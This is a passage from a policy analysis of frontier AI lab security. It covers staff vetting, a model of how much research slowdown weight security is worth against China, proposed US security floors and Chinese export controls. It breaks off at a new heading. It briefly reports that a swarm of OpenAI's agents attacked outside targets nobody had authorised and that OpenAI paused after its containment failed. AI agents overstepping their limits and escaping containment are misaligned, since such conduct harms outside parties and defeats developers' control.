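Suspicion may drive people away even without a ban. Sheehan and Zhuang write that prosecutors indicted a series of Chinese researchers in the United States, but many of the cases later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. Yet 87 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group stayed through this period, so suspicion alone has not caused a mass departure. It may have done more to discourage students who had not yet come.

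Washington tried a nationality rule in June 2026 with its order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them, according to Just Security. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) criticized the June order for its process, lack of transparency and strategic effect. The order did not last long enough to show how many people such a rule would drive out.

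### Vetting by access and conduct

Labs have other ways to reduce leaks. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States already counts as an export to that person's country, and defense and chip companies have dealt with this rule for decades. They write *technology control plans*, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. Just Security proposes that AI labs do the same and match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do:

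| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Check immigration status and government watch lists |
| Using unreleased models, or testing models for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Also review travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |
| Ability to move weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire, closer scrutiny and continuous checks |

The SL5 Standard takes a similar graduated approach. Most foreign employees would notice little, which is an advantage over a ban. But a review of foreign contacts will still burden people with family in China most, so a lab has to distinguish an ordinary visit to parents from a relationship with an official. Otherwise the review becomes, in effect, a nationality rule.

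Chinese nationals would also face more delay than most. The export rules exempt some technology for citizens of partner countries, but not for Chinese citizens. A company that needs a license has to apply for each person separately and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. The plan limits this burden to the few jobs that need controlled technology. The government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals to do weapons-related work, so labs may have to exclude them from some tests of dangerous capabilities.

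A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists vetting among the kinds of help that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies may give willing labs. California law gives applicants the right to request a copy of certain background reports, which makes employers reluctant to commission counterintelligence checks. If the government ran the checks, it could withhold secret intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation. Employees would then have little chance to correct a mistake, so they would need some way to appeal.

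Other measures apply to all staff, regardless of nationality. A lab can record what staff ask its most powerful internal models, give each team a slightly different version of a sensitive document so that a leaked copy identifies its source, and remind departing employees which methods are still secret. These measures work better against copied documents than against conversations. Lohn also recommends visa programs and a more welcoming climate to keep foreign researchers in the country. Better retention reduces lawful departures, which no security measure can prevent.

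More of the know-how may soon be in files. Lohn warned that companies are writing down what used to be in employees' heads so that AI agents can use it, which lets a thief copy experience that once took years to acquire. A lab can restrict access to files more easily than to memories, but only if it restricts its AI systems as well. An AI coding assistant that can read all of a lab's code may suggest a secret method to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it.

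## How large a slowdown security is worth

Strict security makes theft less likely and research slower, so its effect on the American lead depends on which change is larger. One formula can compare them. Pick a future date, and let *p* be the chance that China steals an American frontier model's weights before then. Let *A* be the lead on that date if no theft happens and *B* the lead left after a theft, both in months of model quality. The expected lead, which averages the two outcomes according to their chances, is

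(1 − p) × A + p × B

Strict security lowers *p*. It also lowers *A* by s × T, the speed cost multiplied by the number of months the security runs.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is seven months, the date is 24 months away, and a theft would reduce the lead to two months. Suppose also that strict security would lower the chance of theft from 50% to 20%.

| Security | Chance of theft | Lead if no theft | Expected lead |
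|---|---|---|---|
| No strict security | 50% | 7.0 months | 4.5 months |
| Strict, 5% speed cost | 20% | 5.8 months | 5.0 months |
| Strict, 7.8% speed cost | 20% | 5.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Strict, 15% speed cost | 20% | 3.4 months | 3.1 months |

Strict security is worth having at a 5% speed cost and a mistake at 15%. It breaks even at about 7.8%. If p₀ is the chance of theft without strict security and p₁ the chance with it, the break-even speed cost is

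s* = (p₀ − p₁) × (A − B) / ((1 − p₁) × T)

An early theft does less damage by the chosen date, because a thief short of chips falls behind again. If *B* is five months instead of two, the break-even slowdown drops to about 3.1%. With *B* at two months, a slowdown above 10.4% would not be worth accepting even if security stopped every theft.

The formula slightly overstates how large a slowdown security is worth, because it assumes the slowdown reduces only *A*. A theft erases the effect of the months a lab lost before it, but a slower lab also rebuilds its lead more slowly afterward. If the slowdown reduced *B* as much as *A*, the term (1 − p₁) would disappear and break-even would be 6.3%, or 2.5% for the early theft. The correct break-even is between these figures and the formula's.

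### Which numbers have evidence behind them

There is more evidence about the lead than about the other inputs, but estimates usually range from four to eleven months, which moves break-even from 3.1% to 14.1%. Those estimates also describe the lead today, whereas *A* is a forecast of the lead in two years.

*B* comes from arithmetic about chips, which is sound as far as it goes but depends on who receives the stolen model and when.

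There are only opinions about the value of *p*. In the November 2024 poll behind Dean's forecast, 21 of 27 workshop participants (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. That 78% is a share of people, not a probability, but someone who did put the chance at 78% over five years, with the same risk each year, would put it at about 45% over two. The 50% in the example is therefore within the range of what specialists believe.

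Estimates of how much security would reduce that chance are guesses. So are estimates of how much it would slow a lab down, and no lab has published a figure. In most cases, these two guesses determine whether the security is worth the slowdown.

### What each side must believe

This table shows how the break-even speed cost changes with a person's beliefs. All the rows use 24 months.

| Belief | Chance of theft, without and with strict security | *A* and *B*, in months | Break-even if only *A* shrinks | Break-even if *B* shrinks equally |
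|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 50%, 20% | 7, 2 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Theft is unlikely anyway | 10%, 4% | 7, 2 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A determined state usually gets in | 90%, 80% | 7, 2 | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| The lead could be a year | 50%, 20% | 12, 2 | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Theft is otherwise certain and leaves no lead | 100%, 10% | 7, 0 | 29.2% | 26.3% |

The last row is close to what Aschenbrenner believed in 2024, and on those beliefs the 10% slowdown he was willing to accept is well worth accepting. With the numbers in the worked example, a 10% slowdown is too much. The 50% slowdown that Brundage used as an example of an intolerable one is far above the figure in every row.

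The two figures differ most in the row about a determined state. If theft is nearly certain, the outcome depends on how fast the lab recovers afterward, and a slow lab recovers badly. Anyone who believes theft is that likely should therefore use the lower figure, which supports the view that heavy security isn't worth much slowdown.

Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation give democracies a commanding lead. If that lead were 12 months, a lab could accept twice the slowdown it could with a seven-month lead. Chip controls and lab security support each other in this respect, because a longer lead gives a lab more to lose.

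Supporters of strict security have to believe that it reduces theft enough to justify the slowdown. In the worked example, a 5% slowdown is worthwhile if security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 34% or lower. A 10% slowdown is worthwhile only if security cuts the chance below 4%, which RAND's experts would not promise against the strongest attackers. For opponents, any one of these beliefs can be enough: that the slowdown is in the high single digits or more, that theft is unlikely, that security barely changes the odds of theft, or that a stolen model is worth little.

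### Turning security on late

The worked example assumes strict security for the whole two years. A lab could instead wait, which has an advantage because the effects of an early theft fade. Suppose the monthly risks of theft are the same as in the example, and that a theft in the first year leaves a lead of five months and one in the second year leaves two. With a 5% slowdown, strict security in both years gives an expected lead of about 5.4 months, the same as never having it. Strict security in the second year alone gives 5.7 months. Strict security breaks even at a slowdown of 4.9% if it runs for both years and 8.7% if it runs only in the second.

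This supports Nevo's plan to build the tools now and switch them on later, but only if they can be switched on in time. A six-month delay in the second year would lose more than half of the protection, and 15 of the 27 participants in Dean's poll doubted that SL5 could be reached faster than that, even with over $100 billion of government money. The newsletter AI Lab Watch suggests that AI will probably speed up some security work a great deal before a lab needs SL5, so companies could concentrate now on the parts that AI won't speed up much and on whatever would let AI do the rest.

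Delaying security is less risky for model weights than for algorithmic insights. Situational Awareness argues that labs must lock down their algorithmic insights years before their weights, because they will discover the methods for AGI well before they train it. Securing the weights also achieves less if a thief already has the methods.

### When the lead matters at one moment

An average treats every month of lead as equally valuable, but many people care about the lead mainly when a lab first has AI that can do the lab's research. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a theft at that moment.

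Suppose the labs need at least three months of lead at that moment to test their systems properly, and anything less is useless. The goal is then to maximize their chance of having at least three months. In the worked example, that chance is 50% without strict security. With strict security it is 80%, even if it slows the labs by 15%, because their lead is still 3.4 months if nothing is stolen. By this measure, strict security with a 15% slowdown is clearly better, although it gives a shorter average lead.

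This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the labs need four months instead of three, the same slowdown leaves them short every time. It also leaves them short if the moment comes a year later than expected, because another year at 15% cuts the lead to 1.6 months. Someone who reasons this way therefore needs a fairly good idea of when the moment will come.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development by law, treats the critical moment as a reason to go further. It argues that holding back capabilities while hurrying to improve security could leave the US with a larger lead once AI is superhuman. A LessWrong post from early 2025, *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, is more pessimistic about timing. It predicts that China will steal the first models that speed up research tenfold, and probably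 the first that outdo top human experts, and that security will be good enough to protect only the much stronger models that follow. If that is right, strict security planned for the last stage would come too late for the moment Harjas worries about.

### A thief who keeps trying

The formula uses a single chance of theft, but a state can try repeatedly. Even a lab that meets Dean's standard for a security level has a 5% chance of losing its weights to each two-month attempt, and a state could make 12 such attempts in two years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. That is only slightly below the 50% used in the example for a lab without strict security.

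If an attacker tries nonstop, a lab has to defeat about 98.2% of the attempts to bring the two-year chance of theft down to 20%, though a real attacker may try less often. The first success may also go unnoticed. In another of Dean's polls, ten participants gave an average 47% chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. A lab that doesn't know about the first theft has no reason to prepare for the second, and each new theft renews the thief's advantage before it can fade.

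### Leaks by other routes, and a follower who slows down too

China can also learn from American labs without stealing weights. The measured lead already reflects distillation, but a leak of important new methods would reduce it further. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a leak that does as much damage as stolen weights, and that weight security does nothing to prevent it. The chance of losing the lead is then 65% without strict weight security and 44% with it. The break-even slowdown falls from 6.3% to 4.4%, using the version in which the slowdown also reduces *B*. Cutting the risk of a methods leak from 30% to 10% would justify a further 3.3% slowdown. Measures that protect ideas disrupt research more than weight security does, so they could easily slow a lab by more than that.

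Dependence on American work also makes the slowdown cheaper, because China has less to learn from a slower leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model around that estimate. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by closing a fixed share of the gap each month with what it learns from the leader. In its simplest form, the gap *G* changes each month by

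ν − a − δG

where ν is the leader's pace, *a* the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that learning closes. Learning fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the raw lead suggests.

With a seven-month lead and a year to catch up, *a* is about 0.3 of the leader's normal pace and δ is about 10% a month. A 10% slowdown lasting two years would shrink the lead by 0.9 months instead of 2.4, and even a longer one would never shrink it by much more than one month. The break-even in the worked example rises from 7.8% to about 20%. This is the most favorable result for strict security that doesn't require extreme beliefs about theft, but it depends on one group's judgment about how long China would take to catch up. Gan notes that the follower's dependence on the leader (81% of its progress, for a six-month lead) is a model output that nobody has measured.

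Gan's equation also allows for a benefit that the expected-lead formula leaves out, because security that makes ordinary leaks rarer lowers δ even if no major theft happens. Cutting δ by a tenth would add about 0.7 months to the lead over two years, which alone would offset a slowdown of about 7%. But δ includes published papers, distillation and researchers who move to China, and a lab's security can affect only some of these. Gan's simulation halves δ, which lengthens the time China would need to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9, but lab security alone could hardly reduce δ that much.

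### Harms that have nothing to do with the lead

A stolen model can also do damage directly. To include this, let *H* be the number of months of lead a person would give up to avoid the harm. The expected value becomes

(1 − p) × A + p × (B − H)

and A − B in the break-even formula becomes A − B + H. With *H* at three months, break-even in the worked example rises from 7.8% to 12.5%. A 15% speed cost is acceptable to anyone who would give up at least 4.6 months. Someone who fears a catastrophic cyberattack or a biological weapon more than a Chinese lead could set *H* much higher and accept almost any slowdown.

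*H* depends on who steals the model, though, and is probably highest for criminals. SL3 should stop most criminals and slows research much less than SL4 or SL5, so the risk of misuse is a strong argument for getting every lab firmly to SL3. It is a weaker argument for SL4 and SL5, unless the concern is China's own use of the model. Open-weight models also limit *H*. If an open-weight model with the same dangerous capabilities will come out in five months, preventing a theft delays the misuse by about five months.

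## A security floor that binds only American labs

Congress would have to set a security floor for several companies, whereas the calculation of how much slowdown security is worth treats the country as making a single choice. If Congress required every frontier lab to meet the floor, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to comply, but Moonshot and DeepSeek would not. The American labs would slow down by *s* and the Chinese labs would not slow down, so after *T* months the American lead would be up to *s* × *T* months shorter than without the rule.

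That account of the burden is fair, but it applies to any American rule that takes up a lab's time, and it leaves out what the country gets in return.

### Restraint and protection

Some rules restrain a company for other people's benefit, while others protect the company's own property. A factory that has to filter its smoke pays for the filter while its neighbors breathe the cleaner air, so a foreign competitor with no such rule has lower costs. A bank that has to build a vault also pays for it, but the vault protects the bank's money. A foreign bank without a vault has lower costs, but it loses that advantage once it is robbed.

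The expected-lead formula shows why the difference matters. A rule that lowers the chance of theft from p₀ to p₁ changes the expected lead by

(p₀ − p₁) × (A − B) − (1 − p₁) × s × T

A rule that only restrains American labs doesn't reduce the chance of theft, so it can only shrink their lead. A rule that protects against theft can make up for the slowdown it causes. In the worked example, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 20% adds 1.5 months to the lead and a 5% slowdown removes about one, so the lead grows by about half a month even though the rule requires nothing of Chinese labs.

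Arnold describes supporters of light regulation, including the labs and their lobbyists, as arguing that security protects a lab's own property, so the lab should want it without a law. Nevo answers in an essay for IFP that a lab bears only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't fall. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it secret, the lab may not lose a single customer, even though the country loses months of lead. A strict floor can therefore protect the country and help it compete while partly restraining the lab, so a lab's managers can sincerely oppose it.

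### Testing, weight security and open weights

Three rules that people often discuss together come out differently.

| Rule | Who gains most | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | People a dangerous model could harm | Shrinks the lead in released models |
| Minimum security for weights | The lab and the country | Grows if the fall in theft outweighs the slowdown |
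| Ban on publishing weights | The public and other American labs | Depends on whether the model beats those anyone can already download |

**Testing** mostly restrains labs. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make testing compulsory by giving the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a provision that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A Chinese developer can release a model the day it is ready, so the objection that the rules bind only American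 labs is strongest for testing.

Even so, testing before release delays a lab's work less than it appears to, because the lab can use the model in its own research while the government tests it. A month's wait also keeps distillers away from the model for a month. These advantages disappear if the rule covers internal use, because testing would then slow the research itself. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organizations called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

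Weight security mostly protects the labs it binds. It makes sense to bind only American labs because they have the weights China might steal. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and forcing them to guard the rest would do nothing for the American lead. The remaining objection is about how much the rule slows American labs, which depends on the restriction. Limiting who can copy the weights slows researchers much less than limiting whom they can talk to.

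**A ban on open-weight release** restrains the lab that wants to publish, but it may protect the others. If an American lab published a model better than any Chinese one, Chinese developers could download what they might otherwise have to steal. If the model were worse than Kimi K3, they would gain little, and a ban would only remove an American competitor. The best open-weight models have been Chinese since December 2024, so a general ban would mostly have the second effect. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that companies everywhere want cheap AI they can control and that few competitive American models meet that demand. A general ban would leave those customers to Chinese developers. A ban limited to models better than the best one already available to download would avoid most of that loss.

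### Why one careful lab is not enough

A floor could help in two ways that a single lab's effort can't. The more important is that it would also cover the weaker labs, which China could rob instead of the best-defended one. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which all develop frontier models, signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen over the next two years, independent of the others.

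| Who tightens security | Chance that at least one lab loses its weights |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% |
| One lab, from 20% to 5% | 61% |
| All five, from 20% to 5% | 23% |

A single careful lab barely changes the national risk. If thieves pick the easiest target, the lab's effort helps the country even less, because they steal from a less secure lab instead.

How much China gains by stealing an American lab's models depends on how close that lab is to the frontier. If the leading American lab is seven months ahead of China and the second is one month behind the leader, stealing from the second closes six months of the gap. Stealing from a lab four months behind the leader closes three, and a lab more than seven months behind has nothing better than China's own models. The floor therefore needs to cover every American lab ahead of China, but extending it further would add cost without protecting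 any capability China doesn't already have.

The argument gets weaker if one lab pulls far ahead of the others. If that lab had an unreleased model that did AI research much better than any rival's, the model's weights would be worth far more than the runner-up's, and the leader's security would matter more than any other lab's. Automated AI research makes such a lead more likely.

A floor can also remove the disadvantage of being the first lab to invest in security. Nevo warns that a lab that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage unless the other market leaders follow. A lab that works 10% slower for a year ends up 1.2 months behind its American rivals. If the extra security cuts its chance of theft by 15 percentage points, acting alone is worthwhile only if the lab considers a theft worse than falling eight months behind them (1.2 ÷ 0.15). Few managers would, especially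 if the thief is likely to keep the theft secret. When every American lab has to meet the floor, each keeps its place among the others, though all of them still lose time against China.

The labs could agree on a security floor among themselves, but that is legally risky. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow the improvement of their models, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against them, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nobody knows whether the suit will succeed. A private pact to adopt costly security could invite a similar claim, whereas labs that follow a legal requirement are not conspiring.

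### What binds the labs now

No American law in force requires a lab to reach a particular level of security. Existing rules mostly require large developers to publish a plan and report some incidents.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on the security of weights |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and follow their own plan |
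| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A similar plan, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and the buildings and machines that hold them |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | Nothing compulsory |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing compulsory |
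| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | A published plan that meets federal minimum requirements, and reports of any weight theft |

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Mills reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the law's heavier duties begin. The text published by the legal database Counsel Stack counts the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If Chinese spies copied a frontier model and used it quietly for research, the lab would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

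Lohn told the congressional commission on China that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require incident reporting only in generic terms and cyber defenses only in abstract terms. Illinois passed a law on frontier developers in July 2026, and its disclosure requirements take effect in January.

European law goes further on paper, because it requires developers to protect their models and not only to describe their protections. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It covers developers from any country, including China, that put such a model on the European market. Companies can show that they comply by signing the accompanying Code of Practice, and signatories commit to naming the attackers their security should stop, including criminals and insiders. The Code sets no equivalent of SL4. A developer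 can't both publish weights and guard them, so a carelessly drafted duty to protect weights, whether in European law or an American floor, would amount to a ban on open models. The Code avoids this by ending the duty when the developer publishes the weights and by exempting any model weaker than one that anyone can already download.

Washington has mostly asked AI labs to act voluntarily. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing. The accord that he and six companies signed on September 29 calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists risks from what a model might do, such as hacking other systems or helping to make weapons, but not theft of the model. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence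 Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The administration had still not published its framework for assessing models that month. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

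The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing in Congress to a security floor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan that covers the cybersecurity of their model weights, and the very largest would have to hire licensed outside auditors (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill also closes California's gap by counting any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

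LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January if this Congress does not pass it. A 2024 Senate bill lapsed the same way. It would have required frontier developers to follow cybersecurity standards, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, and an exit poll found that AI and data centers mattered a lot to more than half of voters. But it is still unclear what the majority will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

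Legislators also have to decide whether states may set stricter rules than the federal minimum. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a floor that states can exceed. The Senate draft that Stan described would override state AI laws, which could prevent states from requiring more.

### Lohn's proposals

Lohn wants the federal government to set more specific requirements than the states have, and offers three ways to do it.

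The simplest option is a law that covers only companies with a large computing budget or at least $500 million in revenue, the two measures California uses. Either suggests that a company can afford proper security.

If Congress cannot pass a law, Lohn suggests following the example of pipelines and railways. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees their security, issued cybersecurity directives that both the Biden and Trump administrations upheld. CISA has a similar role for information technology, so Lohn thinks it "may be possible" for CISA to order AI developers to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches. The comparison is shaky because Congress gave the TSA power to regulate the security of transport companies, while CISA's binding directives apply to federal agencies. CISA has also lost staff to layoffs, as Lohn acknowledges, so it might struggle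 to enforce such an order even if courts allowed it. A breach-reporting requirement would be easier to defend and to run than required security measures.

The third proposal would make public support conditional on security. AI companies want energy and water, help with financing, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. Lohn argues that Congress should first demand assurances that the companies can protect the technology, so that China doesn't benefit from American sacrifices. This proposal best answers the complaint that the burden is one-sided, because the lab gets something in return. Opening a data center six months earlier could be worth more to a lab than the time its staff lose to approvals. Arnold makes a similar case for treating security spending as a joint investment by the government and the labs. Conditions on support would not bind a lab that wanted nothing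 from Washington, but a company that needs a new power supply for every big data center is unlikely to be in that position.

### What a floor can get wrong

Security has large fixed costs, which fall hardest on small companies. A program costing $25 million a year would take 5% of revenue at a lab with $500 million in sales, but 0.1% at a lab with $25 billion. A revenue threshold exempts small labs. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But this would also exempt a start-up with rich investors, few customers and a frontier model, which could be the easiest lab to steal from. A compute threshold would cover that start-up, and the government could then pay for some of its security.

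Compute thresholds also become outdated. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about an eighth as many in two years. A law with a fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. The FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust the threshold. Rules about particular defenses become outdated even faster, because attackers also use AI. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will nearly triple during the 180 days the bill allows for writing the first requirements.

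A lab can also pass an audit and still be vulnerable to spies. This is especially likely when the audit relies on published plans, because a lab has reason to promise only what it already does, and it can't publish the details outsiders would need to judge its security. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of ten controls for that reason or a similar one. Nevo proposes testing defenses instead of reviewing paperwork. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the labs' systems every quarter, using software flaws nobody else knows about, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees, and the labs would have to fix whatever weaknesses the attackers found. Cybersecurity Dive describes a more modest bill, which would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine the measures protecting model weights.

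An American lab could not escape a security floor by moving its data center abroad if the rule binds the company wherever it trains. Moving the company itself is harder, because its staff, investors and customers are mostly in the United States and the US government controls exports of the chips it needs. Individual researchers can leave much more easily, so the security requirements most likely to push development abroad are those that make daily work unpleasant.

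Labs in allied countries would be outside the floor from the beginning. This matters little for now, because the strongest models of 2026 are all American or Chinese. It would matter more if a French or Japanese developer came within a few months of the frontier, because China could then steal from that developer instead of from an American lab. Allied governments also test American models, and each such arrangement gives more people unusual access. Conner notes that nobody outside the government knows whether the federal framework lets labs share models with other governments.

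### Are Chinese labs untouched?

An American security floor would not bind Chinese labs. But the Chinese government has also begun to protect the country's AI, and some of its measures could burden those labs more than securing their servers would.

In April 2026 Chinese regulators stopped Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion. By July officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to China's most advanced models. They were also discussing whether to use national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology, according to Reuters' sources relayed in Zafar's *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026). Andrew Polk, host of the Trivium China Podcast, cited reports that the Ministry of Commerce was leading the talks, that Zhipu was also involved, and that the talks might lead to limits on sending training data and model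 weights abroad.

The distinction between restraint and protection applies to these plans too. Harsher punishment for thieves protects Chinese labs and burdens them little, though it may frighten staff who talk to foreigners. Export controls on weights would restrain the labs, because free downloads made their models popular abroad.

Schaefer expects the ministry to use powers it already has. It could add model weights to the list of goods with military uses, as it did with rare earths, and require a license for each export. Or it could use the catalog of restricted technologies that Beijing invoked to stop an unapproved sale of TikTok. Schaefer guesses that people abroad could use a new model online immediately, but that the developer would have to pass a security review before publishing the weights.

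Such a review could take a long time, because the ministry is slow to approve exports and has no expertise in AI safety. When China began licensing exports of data, Schaefer says, regulators had no clear definition of safe data, and no official wanted to be the one who approved a disaster. Approvals were held up for two and a half years. A delay of even six months in publishing weights would be about as long as the whole American lead. The delay might do little harm, however, if most customers stop switching models every month, which Schaefer considers possible. President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI that same month, so Beijing may settle on a light review.

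These were plans in July, but Beijing had already slowed its own labs in another way, by holding back most of the H200 chips they had ordered. Schaefer cites this as a case of Beijing putting self-sufficiency ahead of its companies' ability to compete.

Chinese labs carry security burdens too, which weakens the claim that only Americans do. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Chinese labs would face the same burdens whether or not Congress passed a floor. The objection also depends on whether an American rule would lead Beijing to impose more. The July talks came within weeks of Washington's order restricting Anthropic's models, which suggests some imitation. But Beijing had its own reasons, including the Manus sale and worry about what Mythos could do to Chinese networks.

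## How tighter security changes the competition itself

Tighter security may change how the United States and China behave, as well as slowing American labs and making them harder to steal from. The calculations so far leave out these changes in behavior. An American lab that no longer fears theft might be more willing to slow down, while the Chinese government might be more willing to attack American labs if it can no longer see what they are doing.

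### Spending the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making models reliably do what their developers intend, before they reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

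*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China's projects. Lab security therefore matters to his plan, because theft could erase the lead that allows a slowdown.

In the earlier worked example, the American lead was seven months, and a theft cut it to two. Suppose a lab wants to delay its most dangerous step for safety work and will accept a 20% chance of falling behind China as a result. If the chance of an unnoticed theft is 50%, the lab can delay by only two months. If strict security cuts that chance to 20% and slows research by 5%, the lab can delay by 5.8 months. The time for safety work nearly triples, although the expected lead grows by only half a month.

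By this measure, strict security is worth a slowdown of up to about 21%, but the result depends on how much risk the lab accepts. A lab that will accept only a 10% chance of falling behind gains nothing when the chance of theft drops to 20%, and one that will accept 50% could have used the whole seven months anyway.

Holding a model back for testing also increases the need for security, because the model stays on the lab's servers longer. At the example's monthly risks, five extra months of testing carry a 13% chance of theft without strict security and about 4.5% with it.

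Harjas draws the stronger conclusion that America should not let its labs push the frontier at all until they can keep out state hackers, because the theft of an automated researcher would leave them "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until both alignment and security are much better. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an advance at a poorly secured lab brings both countries closer to dangerous AI without widening the gap between them.

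Halting AI development until labs reach SL5 could use up the lead that the halt was meant to protect. Dean expected a crash effort to take about 12 months to raise the security of model weights from SL3 to SL5, and the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. It makes more sense for labs to keep improving and selling ordinary products but hold off on building an automated researcher until they can guard it.

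### Would the labs spend it?

rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, doubts that they would. Leading executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023 and then sped up. In September 2026 they endorsed pacing, and within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic released models that beat their own previous best scores. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn are evidence that a lab can stop, but the company stopped because its containment had failed, which is different from choosing to use up a lead.

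A lab that slows down alone also loses ground to its American rivals, so Amodei's plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he went further and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

Security makes a slowdown feasible, but it takes an agreement or a law to make one likely. IFP treats security and measures to slow development as parts of one program. It published 23 recommendations after more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked Washington in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. The recommendations include consensus guidelines for protecting weights, which IFP lists with chip controls as ways to give the United States more time.

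By contrast, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that slowing AI development helps China. This objection is most convincing against labs that slow down while their security is weak, because they would lose part of their lead by waiting and could lose the rest to theft.

### What a rival makes of a locked lab

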